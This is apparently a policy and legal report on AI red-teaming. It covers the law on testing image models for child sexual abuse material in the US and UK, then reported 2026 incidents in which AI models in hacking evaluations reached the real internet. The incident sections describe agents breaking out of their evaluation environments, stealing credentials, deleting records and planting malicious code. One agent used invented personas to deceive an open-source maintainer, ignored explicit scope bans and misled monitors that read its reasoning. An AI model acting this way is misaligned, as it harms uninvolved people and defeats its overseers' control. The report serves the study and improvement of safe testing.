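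Anthropic has also circulated a draft federal bill, summarized in the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the largest developers and their models, and the bill would protect whistleblowers. Neither measure would help a researcher who tests Claude from home, because she is not a registered evaluator and has no employer to report.

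## Testing for sexual images that are illegal to create, from 2024

The most direct way to prove that an image generator can produce CSAM is to generate some, which is a crime in most countries whatever the tester's purpose. Neither a contract nor a developer's safe harbor protects a tester from criminal charges. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues therefore asked governments to issue clear guidelines for testing whether models generate illegal content and, where appropriate, to create safe harbors for such testing.

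A tester who obtains a weapons recipe can store it securely, and it will probably hurt nobody unless it leaks. The Stanford researchers Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argue in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that CSAM is different because creating it already does harm. Their argument is most convincing when the image shows a real child. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, describe synthetic images of children with no history of abuse and new images of known survivors. The argument is less convincing for an invented child in a picture that nobody sees, but a tester cannot be sure that a face is invented, because it may resemble a child in the training data.

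The problem is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds CSAM and gets it removed, assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*. The much larger American figures are harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of CSAM in the United States, received over 440,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. Amazon alone filed hundreds of thousands of reports in that period. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on NCMEC's form.

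### Real, altered and invented children in US law

Whether an image is illegal under US federal law depends partly on whether it shows a real child.

| Image | Position under federal law |
|---|---|
| Abuse of a real child | Illegal to make, share or possess |
| A real child's picture, altered to look sexually explicit | Illegal to share or possess; lower courts have generally upheld the ban |
| An invented child, obscene | Illegal to produce or share; the Constitution may protect possession at home |
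| An invented child, not obscene | Generally protected speech |

The last two rows follow from *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show minors, because it covered material that was not obscene and involved no real child. Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which bans obscene images of minors whether or not the minors exist. Producing such an image carries five to 20 years in prison. Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains that the section survives *Ashcroft* because it requires the images to be obscene.

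In *United States v. Anderegg*, prosecutors used this law to charge a Wisconsin man with using an AI image generator to make obscene images of fictional minors. In 2025 the judge let that charge go ahead but dismissed a charge of possessing the images, because a 1969 ruling lets people keep obscene material in their own homes. The government appealed the dismissal. Even if the dismissal stands, it would not protect a red team, which creates images and usually works in an office.

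The law has a narrow defense for people who end up with one or two illegal images and promptly destroy them or report them to the police. This defense might help a tester whose model unexpectedly produces such an image, but it was not designed for someone who sets out to make them.

US law is looser on fake sexual images of adults. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images without consent, or to threaten to, but not to create them. A red team therefore does not break that law by privately testing whether a model will generate a fake nude from an adult's photograph, though it should still use a volunteer's photograph.

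### What a company must report

Section 2258A of the code requires online providers to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC. They have no general duty to look for it, but Traverse Legal's *Does My AI Company Have to Report Illegal Content?* warns that a company that inspects its model's outputs may find material that it then has to report.

Since 2024, providers have also had to preserve the contents of their reports for a year, so a safety team cannot delete an illegal image as it might delete a stranger's address. The team should decide before the test who will report an unexpected image and who will keep it secure.

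Reports from tests can also waste investigators' time, since the police may look for a suspect and a victim when there is neither. The Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, has written a standard template that companies can use to tell NCMEC that an image came from a red-team test. The group describes it in *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026).

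The STOP CSAM Act, a 2025 federal bill, would add pressure to label such reports correctly. Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) explains that a platform that knowingly omitted reasonably available information about AI's role could face a civil penalty of $50,000 to $250,000.

### What companies do and what they fear

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (September 2025) says that it is "illegal to red team AI models with CSAM—even simulated". This statement is broader than the law. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the First Amendment protects some AI-generated images, though not faked sexual images of real girls. OpenAI's statement is still sound advice for testers, because they can't know what a model will draw until it has drawn it, and a jury would decide whether the image is obscene only after the tester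 had been charged.

Pfefferkorn and her colleagues studied these fears in a report summarized in Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. They interviewed 52 people between mid-2024 and early 2025, including platform staff, police, teachers and victims, and found that legal risk was hindering red teaming at mainstream AI companies. Only some of the interviewees worked on AI models, so the interviews are better evidence that the fear exists than of how many companies have given up testing. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that some developers test harmless stand-ins for the illegal material, while others avoid such tests.

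In 2024, Meta, Microsoft and others nevertheless committed to principles that include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, wrote the principles. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, found that few companies would discuss what they did. An Anthropic spokesperson said that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but the company did not explain how. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company has found a careful, lawful method or is doing very little.

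Even Thorn does less of this research than it would like. David Rust-Smith, one of its engineers, told Mithani that there was too much uncertainty about which parts were legally risky.

Kale and colleagues, writing mainly about the United States, explain that hotlines such as NCMEC are allowed to hold CSAM but not to test whether a model can generate it. Law enforcement is allowed to do both but may lack the money or expertise. Developers have the expertise but are not allowed to do either.

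Researchers who test a model without the developer's invitation are in the worst position. OpenAI bans anyone who tries to generate CSAM and reports them to NCMEC. It would be reckless to rely on explaining afterward that the attempt was research.

Some companies may also fear that test results would increase their legal risk. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, conclude that under German law, the people responsible for a model can be criminally liable for supporting a user's offense. Liability depends mainly on intent, and the quality of the model's content moderation can affect the assessment. A developer who has seen a model fail and releases it unchanged would presumably find it harder to deny intent than one who never tested it. This creates a perverse incentive not to test, though a developer who tests and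 then fixes the model should be in a better position than either.

### What lawful substitutes can show

A developer can start by checking the training data. Hotlines share hashes of known CSAM, so the developer can find and remove copies without anyone looking at them. AI classifiers can flag images that are not yet on any hash list. These checks are valuable because researchers have found CSAM in data used to train popular models, but both miss some images.

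Clean training data would not prove that a model is safe, because models can combine features that appear only separately in that data. Kale and colleagues trained image models on harmless pictures of people with blond hair and people wearing glasses, but never of anyone with both, and the models could still generate blond people in glasses. Another team removed about 94% of the pictures of children from a model's training data and found that the model could still generate a child wearing glasses. These experiments do not show whether a particular product would produce CSAM, since its other safeguards might prevent it.

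Developers can also check, without creating anything illegal, whether a model has the separate, lawful abilities that would together make it dangerous. Thorn recommends this kind of reasoning. But a product may have those abilities and reliably refuse to combine them, so the check cannot distinguish a well-protected model from a poorly protected one.

Much child-safety testing involves no illegal images. A team can check whether a chatbot recognizes that an adult is grooming a child, or whether an image editor refuses to undress an adult volunteer. The Tech Coalition recommends asking child-safety specialists and lawyers which risks a team can test directly and which need a substitute. It also suggests testing in several languages and over multi-step conversations, because offenders won't limit themselves to a fixed list of prompts.

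Once a product is public, companies can learn from real attempts to misuse it and share what they find with one another. This makes later tests more realistic but comes too late to prevent the first abuse.

The Tech Coalition says that lawful tests provide meaningful insight despite their limits. The UK government was more pessimistic in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which it published to justify a new testing law. It wrote that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail or verify the effectiveness of any interventions". The claim about identifying failures is too sweeping, because lawful tests can expose a bad safeguard. For example, an image editor that undresses an adult volunteer has plainly failed. The claim about verification is more defensible, because a lawful substitute cannot establish that a safeguard will stop CSAM.

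Kale and colleagues suggest research into auditing a model without producing a finished image, for instance by examining its internal workings, which could eventually reduce the legal problem. They say nobody has yet explored using such methods to check whether a model can generate CSAM, and that researchers who sought out suspect models to try them on could put themselves at legal risk.

### Grok and the call for a US safe harbor

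Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs without their consent. Reuters called it a "mass digital undressing spree", according to Tech Policy Press' *The Policy Implications of Grok's Mass Digital Undressing Spree*. By early February, Ofcom and Britain's data protection regulator had opened investigations, and so had authorities in the EU and California. Duckworth (2026) noted in *X Marks The Spot* that Ofcom could investigate X, the social network where the images spread, but not xAI as the chatbot's maker, because Britain's online safety law did not cover every kind of chatbot.

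Pfefferkorn responded with an essay in the New York Times. According to a summary by Newser, she called for immediate congressional hearings and a legal safe harbor for responsibly testing AI models for CSAM. She pointed out that the Justice Department's 2022 protection for security researchers came only after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, agreed that the law needed to change, but in *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* he doubted that xAI was much interested in making its model safer. His doubt is reasonable, because a tester could have used a picture of a consenting adult to discover that Grok would undress people, without any new law. The scandal shows how much harm a mainstream product can do when its safeguards fail, but it is weak evidence that the ban on testing caused the failure. A safe harbor would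 have mattered for the narrower question of whether any extra protections for children worked.

In a 2025 interview with Mithani, Pfefferkorn described several ways to provide legal protection. She thought a narrow federal law would do the most good. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter promising not to prosecute, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw either. Companies could also make private agreements with the department, though she did not think this would work for the whole industry.

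Offenders could pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn suggested legally protecting only people whom a company employs or has under contract. This safeguard is sensible, but it would exclude independent researchers who test products without an invitation. Excluding them is easier to justify here than for tests of bias or ordinary jailbreaks, because a mistake about someone's motives could give a child abuser legal protection.

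She also said a safe harbor faced a political obstacle because some people in Congress saw it as a favor to large technology companies, which they would rather punish.

Arkansas's law on possessing CSAM has an exception for adversarial testing. Federal prosecutors can still bring charges under federal law, so a company that relied on the state exception would be taking a serious risk. OpenAI supports a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which it says would protect responsible work to detect and reduce such material, but the bill would not protect against federal charges either.

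In July 2026, Kale and colleagues still described prompting a model for CSAM as illegal in the United States. They urged policymakers to let vetted institutions test whether models can produce it, under secure, limited conditions. The Tech Coalition also asked that month for a legal environment that allows clearly defined safety testing.

### Britain's new offense and its power to authorize testers

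British law distinguishes less between real and invented children. Since 1994 it has treated a realistic computer-made image as a "pseudo-photograph", which is illegal even if the child does not exist, as Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains. A 2009 law covers certain drawings and other images that do not look like photographs.

The law already provides a defense for someone who proves that making an image was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer might argue that its test prevented crime, but would have to prove this in court after someone had been charged. The government evidently did not think this gave companies enough certainty, since it described them as legally blocked from testing or facing significant legal risk.

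Since February 6, 2026, it has also been an offense in Britain to create an intimate image of an adult, or ask someone else to create one, without that adult's consent, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. A tester who asked a chatbot to undress a stranger in a photograph could therefore commit a crime even if the chatbot refused. The same test would not be a crime if the person in the photograph were a volunteer who had given informed consent.

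The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, adds offenses aimed at the tools and a way to authorize tests.

| Provision | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 72 | Bans making, adapting, possessing or supplying a CSAM image-generator in England and Wales | Not in force as of late August 2026 |
| Section 99 | Bans making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images | In force since June 29, 2026 |
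| Section 111 | Allows ministers to create a legal defense for authorized testers | Power in force since June 29, 2026, but it needs regulations |

Section 72 defines an image-generator as any program, file or service that someone has made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The UK Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says that the offense will not criminalize AI developers and is meant for offenders who optimize models to produce child sexual abuse material. The definition supports this, because ordinary image models are not made for that purpose.

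Section 72 provides a defense for a person who received a generator without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and for a person who had no reason to suspect what it was. Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have defenses for their official work. A person also has a defense if they prove that they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

That last defense could help a police contractor who examines a model seized from an offender. The equivalent defense for making an illegal image is stricter because it requires proof that making the image was *necessary*. The contractor might therefore have a good defense for possessing the model but a weaker one for running it.

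Section 99, by contrast, lets a company that has made or supplied a generator of fake intimate images defend itself by proving that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using it to make images without consent. This gives companies a reason to test their safeguards, since one that never did would struggle to prove that defence.

Section 111 could solve the testers' problem. It covers tests of whether someone has made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and of whether people could use it for that purpose. Prohibited material includes CSAM, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. It can also include text. The minister responsible explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that the power would cover advice on grooming techniques. Possessing written guidance on abusing children is already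 an offense in Britain, so a chatbot's transcript could put a tester at legal risk.

Section 111 took effect automatically two months after the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law. But it protects nobody until ministers write regulations, both houses of Parliament approve them, and the government authorizes particular testers. There was no public sign of regulations or authorizations by early December 2026. If none exist, a British developer that generated CSAM in a test would face much the same legal risk as in 2024.

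### Conditions for authorized testers

The government described its plans in the November 2025 memorandum. Ministers could attach conditions to an authorization and later change, suspend or withdraw it. Testers might have to pay fees to cover the cost of the scheme. Parliament would vote on the regulations but not on each authorization, because the government wanted to add testers quickly. Ministers could also authorize their own staff.

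Regulations could make it a crime to break the conditions, punishable by a fine at most. That seems light compared with the prison sentences for the underlying offenses, and a large company could easily afford most fines. The act leaves to the regulations whether a tester who breaks the conditions also loses the defense. If she does, prosecutors could charge her like anyone else who had made the images.

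Ministers named AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects the government to authorize only a small number of organizations. AISI says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that it will work with the Home Office and outside experts on conditions to prevent leaks, set clear limits on tests and protect researchers' wellbeing.

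AISI and Thorn have also published a safety protocol for developers and for platforms that host other people's models. It recommends ways to make models harder to misuse, monitoring, access controls and procedures for responding to abuse. It is meant to guide what companies do with test results and does not authorize anyone to create illegal images.

AISI acknowledges that testing before release cannot prevent all misuse, especially of models that people can download and modify. Kale and colleagues say that most AI-generated abuse material comes from these open models, so the limitation is serious. But a developer cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, which makes testing it before release particularly valuable.

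A British authorization would also have no legal force abroad. If an authorized tester in London sent an illegal image to an engineer in California, both could be breaking US law. International companies would have to keep the images in Britain and share only written findings with colleagues abroad, such as which safeguard failed.

### Objections to authorized testing

The most basic objection is that an authorized test still creates images of child sexual abuse. The children in them cannot consent. A model trained on abuse images may also produce the likeness of a real victim, and it may be little comfort to her that the tester had a license.

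Medical challenge trials should be a last resort and use the lowest dose possible, and the same standard suits these tests. A developer should start with lawful substitutes and fix whatever they reveal. If it still needs an authorized test, it should stop that test at the first confirmed failure. One image is enough reason to delay a release, so making 500 more to calculate a precise failure rate would be hard to justify.

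Stopping early conflicts with the Tech Coalition's advice to test on a large enough scale to distinguish a systematic weakness from a rare one. The conflict is smaller when safeguards work, because a developer can then test a fix thousands of times while creating few or no illegal images. A classifier can check the results so that people rarely have to look at them. Kale and colleagues also recommend consulting survivors about the risk of revictimization. Their recommendation is about cleaning training data, but survivors' views would be at least as relevant to testing.

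Another objection is that legal protection could shelter negligent companies. A developer might advertise its status as an authorized tester, then ignore what it finds. Section 111 at least covers only testing, so it offers no defense to a company that releases a model it knows to be unsafe. Ministers could strengthen this safeguard by requiring testers to report serious failures to the government and retest after a fix.

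They should be more careful about publishing the number of failures. The Tech Coalition points out that 500 harmful outputs mean something very different in 1,000 attempts than in 10 million, and that a company may find more problems because its testing has improved. The coalition represents companies that would prefer not to publish embarrassing numbers, but its reasoning is correct, because publishing raw totals would reward companies for testing less.

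Some campaigners think the British scheme is too weak because it is voluntary. The NSPCC, a children's charity, said testing must be compulsory, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing*. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* calls for a broader legal requirement that AI products be safe by design. Their case is strong, because the companies that most need testing may be the least likely to volunteer. The main argument against a duty is that it could oblige many more companies to create and handle illegal images, when the government wants few companies to do so.

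A law could avoid this by requiring developers to submit their models to one of a few authorized testers instead of running the tests themselves. The 2026 act has no such requirement for CSAM testing.

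## Tests that broke into outsiders' systems in 2026

In 2026, several AI models taking hacking tests reached computer systems outside those tests and broke into some of them. The owners of those systems had not agreed to take part, and the testers could not consent for them.

Many of these tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises. The testers build a network for a fictional company, hide a piece of data on it (the flag), and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. They usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for hacking, to measure the most it can do. With the filters off, outsiders depend on the boundary of the exercise for protection.

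In the first case to become public, Hugging Face reported an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the cause on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

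Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude seemed to have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents across six runs. Four of those runs affected the same company. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had built the exercises.

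Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet open. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag, an omission that would have harmed nobody if the network had been closed.

In the most serious incident, the fictional target's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, obtained passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic said in a later report that the model had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Irregular or Anthropic could probably have avoided the mix-up by looking up the invented name before the test.

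In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public code library for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that check new software. One of the systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that firm's live database.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic initially found this somewhat encouraging, but when its researchers replayed the run, the model usually kept attacking.

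The July count was also too low because the first search had missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It withdrew much of this account in September. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, it classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, it had clearly made that classification only about 1% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased toward whatever let it continue.

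The models' poor reasoning and the failure to cut the exercises off from the internet both contributed to the incidents, but the missing isolation matters more to outsiders. Anthropic believes that isolating the exercises as intended would have prevented every incident, however badly the models reasoned.

### The student who warned a maintainer

The UK's AISI intentionally allowed internet access in its tests, which compared two simulated networks using seven models over 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between July 25 and July 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

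One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions. It had decided that two software developers were part of the exercise, though neither had any connection to AISI or the test. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent spent 34 hours trying to get harmful code into a real open-source project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer and sent the developers messages and files under false names.

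Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the code and warned the maintainer. The agent denied that anything was wrong, then used a second fake account to vouch for the first. Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI. He told Reuters he had begun to doubt his conclusions, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. He checked the code again and confirmed it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

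AISI found no evidence that the test caused real-world harm. That is fair if harm means a compromised computer, but the test deceived people and used up their time, as the Minnesota researchers had done to Linux's maintainers. It also led a student to distrust a correct judgment. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

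AISI did not specifically instruct the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. It explained that the need for such instructions had not previously been clear with alignment-trained models. In some runs, it also used a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible without exceeding the intended scope. The faulty prompt does not fully explain what happened, since an agent sometimes misbehaved even with the instructions it needed.

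### Google and Meta

Google's and Meta's cases are less well documented. According to *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May. Meta disclosed in August that something similar had happened when an outside firm tested its Muse Spark 1.1 model.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., AISI, 2026) cites both cases as evidence that the problem affects more than one developer's models. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has also disclosed unwanted behavior by its agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

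### When outsiders found out

The testers differed greatly in how soon they told outside organizations about the break-ins. Once told, an organization can change its passwords, restore deleted records and warn its customers.

| Test | When it affected outsiders | Who noticed | When those affected heard from the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face, which reported an intrusion on July 16; OpenAI also saw unusual activity | By July 21 |
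| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Anthropic, on July 23 and 24 | From July 27 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | By September 9 |
| AISI | July 25 to 28 | Demir, and AISI's security team on July 28 | By about August 4 |

Anthropic notified Irregular on July 27 and tried to notify all three organizations the same day. By July 30 it had reached two of them, neither of which had detected the activity, and was still trying to reach the third. By September it had notified everyone affected, including the victims of the fourth incident.

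The three days between discovery and notice mattered less than the roughly three months that had passed since the earliest of these incidents, but a company whose passwords have leaked would still want to know three days sooner.

AISI had to find people who had appeared to its agent mainly as usernames. Before publishing its report, it told GitHub, where most of the deception took place. This was sensible because GitHub could reach people whom AISI could not easily identify. The two organizations removed what the agent had left behind and notified the users it had dealt with, which also served as a belated debriefing. AISI also contacted other affected parties, and SC Media lists Demir and the maintainer among those it told.

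OpenAI found that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. It promised to notify the services' owners directly, so the account holders may depend on those services to tell them.

In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced plans for procedures to deal with incidents involving AI agents. The procedures would cover how to support the people affected, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

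### Whether a clear scope would have helped

In July, Anthropic thought a clearer prompt might be a simple part of the solution. It believed Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in and out of scope.

Better evidence was available by September. Researchers replayed Mythos 5's run from points just before it did something harmful, and inserted a reminder from the user that only the systems named in its task were in scope and that it should not interact with any others. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing it had read, it stopped at once in 90% of replays. That fell to 55% when the model had taken one turn since reading the reminder, and to 40% after three turns.

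Järviniemi and colleagues tested a different kind of message in October. During a long task, a model's software periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary, which the model uses to continue. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the harmful code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The model continued its task from there, while a simulator generated all the responses so that nothing could reach the real internet.

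The researchers ran this test 25 times at each of nine levels, from no additions to all 16. The attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 additions Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run.

These results don't contradict each other. Anthropic's reminder limited what the model could touch, while most of AISI's additions were facts about the target. Such facts protect outsiders' systems only if the model draws the right conclusion from them and acts on it.

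Mythos 5 was particularly good at avoiding the conclusion that its surroundings were real. In its PyPI run, for example, it took the calendar date of 2026 as proof that they were staged. A rule that puts every unlisted system off limits applies whether or not the model thinks a target is real.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 attacked even though it would usually say, if asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. AISI's experiment therefore also shows that ignorance was not the model's main problem. Five other models that AISI tested, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked when they said that doing so would cause real harm. Testers can't rely on a model to act on what it knows about a target.

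An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 facts, Mythos 5 continued in three of 25 runs, down from all 25. This supports Anthropic's view that clear instructions help, but a model that ignores a direct ban in three of 25 runs is still too dangerous to connect to strangers' computers.

Both experiments intervened partway through a task, when the model already had a plan. A rule given at the start might work better because the model would not yet be committed to a plan. It might also work worse, since some of these runs lasted more than 30 hours and Anthropic's reminder lost much of its effect within three turns. Järviniemi and colleagues add that testers would often put the scope in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight than in a summary of earlier work.

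In a larger experiment, AISI researchers built 100 simulated exercises, each with a target that they described as in scope. Mythos 5 still tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer. Anthropic's newer models almost never did, but they were also more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, so they might behave worse when they don't suspect it.

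How testers write the scope probably matters too. In the replays, Mythos 5 occasionally argued that the maintainer must be a legitimate target because the exercise's list of forbidden targets omitted them. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that nobody would think to put an unrelated stranger on such a list. It is safer to list what the model may touch and forbid everything else, as the terms for the bank's test do.

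A clear scope would probably have helped most in Anthropic's worst incident. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as in scope because the names matched and it was reachable. When researchers replayed the run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A good prompt would have reduced the danger with Mythos 5 but not removed it.

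### What the testers changed

The organizations have changed how they decide what a test may reach. Internet access used to be standard in AISI's hacking tests, but staff now have to justify it. AISI also checks that a model can solve each task by the intended route, because a nearly impossible task gives the model a reason to try other routes. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and was ready to resume most of its testing around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

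Anthropic's checks before release now include an exercise that can't be solved within its scope, to see whether the model gives up or attacks someone else's systems. OpenAI tightened the controls on its research systems and accepted that this would slow its research.

Supplier checks matter most to Anthropic because the same partner built the exercises in all four of its incidents. Irregular was still doing its own investigation when a spokesperson commented for Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*. Anthropic admitted that carefully checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the mistake sooner. It has since set requirements for outside partners to meet before running unreleased models without hacking filters. AISI ran its tests in its own research environment, so it had to correct its own practices rather than a contractor's.

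Monitoring had been weak at both organizations. AISI's general security system flagged the unsanctioned activity three days after it began, but staff then shut everything down within an hour. Anthropic discovered its incidents only when it went looking for them. Both have since introduced live monitoring that can block an action before it does damage. AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of its past tests by August, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

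Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents. The live monitors reliably caught the bad behavior. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterward missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. A monitor should therefore check a model's actions against a list of the systems the model is allowed to access, regardless of the model's explanation.

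Disclosure has improved, though more for the public than for victims. Anthropic is setting up a process to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behavior, and OpenAI issued three notices about incidents in August and September. All three organizations asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

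A published report is a poor substitute for calling the company whose database a model has entered. Testing firms often promise to tell clients about incidents within hours, and they could set a similar deadline for notifying outsiders, who have had no chance to prepare.

### Realism and people who never agreed

AISI allowed internet access because real attackers can download tools and look things up. A model tested offline may therefore seem less dangerous than it is. If its developer then releases it with weak safeguards, many more people could be hurt than in any of these tests.

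Simulations are also becoming less convincing. In 89% of runs of AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the results it was getting were fabricated. A model may behave differently when its actions appear to have no real consequences. The accidents also revealed more severe misconduct than Anthropic's pre-release checks had led it to expect.

Nobody asked the outsiders whether they accepted the risk. Testing on the open internet was also less realistic than the testers might have hoped, because Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Once AISI knew what to look for, it reproduced the behavior hundreds of times without contacting any outsiders. AISI says it allowed internet access so that agents could download tools for their task, but testers can often supply those tools from a controlled copy. AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker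 models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

Open internet access is therefore hard to justify as a default. Where a test needs real services, testers could let a model read and download freely but require a person's approval before it sends, uploads or signs up for anything. They could also recruit organizations willing to be targets. The approvals would slow tests and interrupt some attacks before they finished. This loss is modest because testers already learn much of what they want to know when a model requests approval to send malware to an outsider.

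## Legal liability and reporting duties after the 2026 break-ins

Some of the escaped models used stolen passwords to enter strangers' computers and take their data. A person who did the same would probably have committed a federal crime, because nobody had authorized the access. But a hacking conviction also depends on what the accused intended or knew, and no person at OpenAI or Anthropic chose the outside companies as targets. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an August analysis for the law firm Ballard Spahr, points out that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

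### What the accused must have meant

The main offenses in section 1030, the CFAA's core provision, require different states of mind.

| Offense | What prosecutors must prove about the accused's mind | Difficulty after an escaped test |
|---|---|---|
| Access, (a)(2) | Intended to access a computer without authorization | The developer meant the model to attack only the exercise |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | Knew of the access and intended to defraud | The developer had no plan to cheat anyone |
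| Damage, (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly caused the sending of code or a command, and intended damage | Any damage the developer intended was to simulated systems |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intended the unauthorized access and was reckless about damage | Same as for the access offense |
| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intended the unauthorized access | Same as for the access offense |

In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the access offense. The Senate committee wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991). The testers' accounts of the 2026 break-ins fit that description fairly well. Anthropic, for example, believed that its exercises were offline and their targets fictional.

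A prosecutor might try to treat the agent's intent as the developer's. US companies can be criminally liable for what employees intend in the course of their work, but an AI agent is not an employee. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks an agent's intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026).

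### Whether disabling safeguards is enough

Cohen and colleagues suggest a way around this problem. They argue that a company may be reckless if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, switches off its safeguards and leaves it some connection to outside networks. Section 1030(a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage, so they see a plausible case under it.

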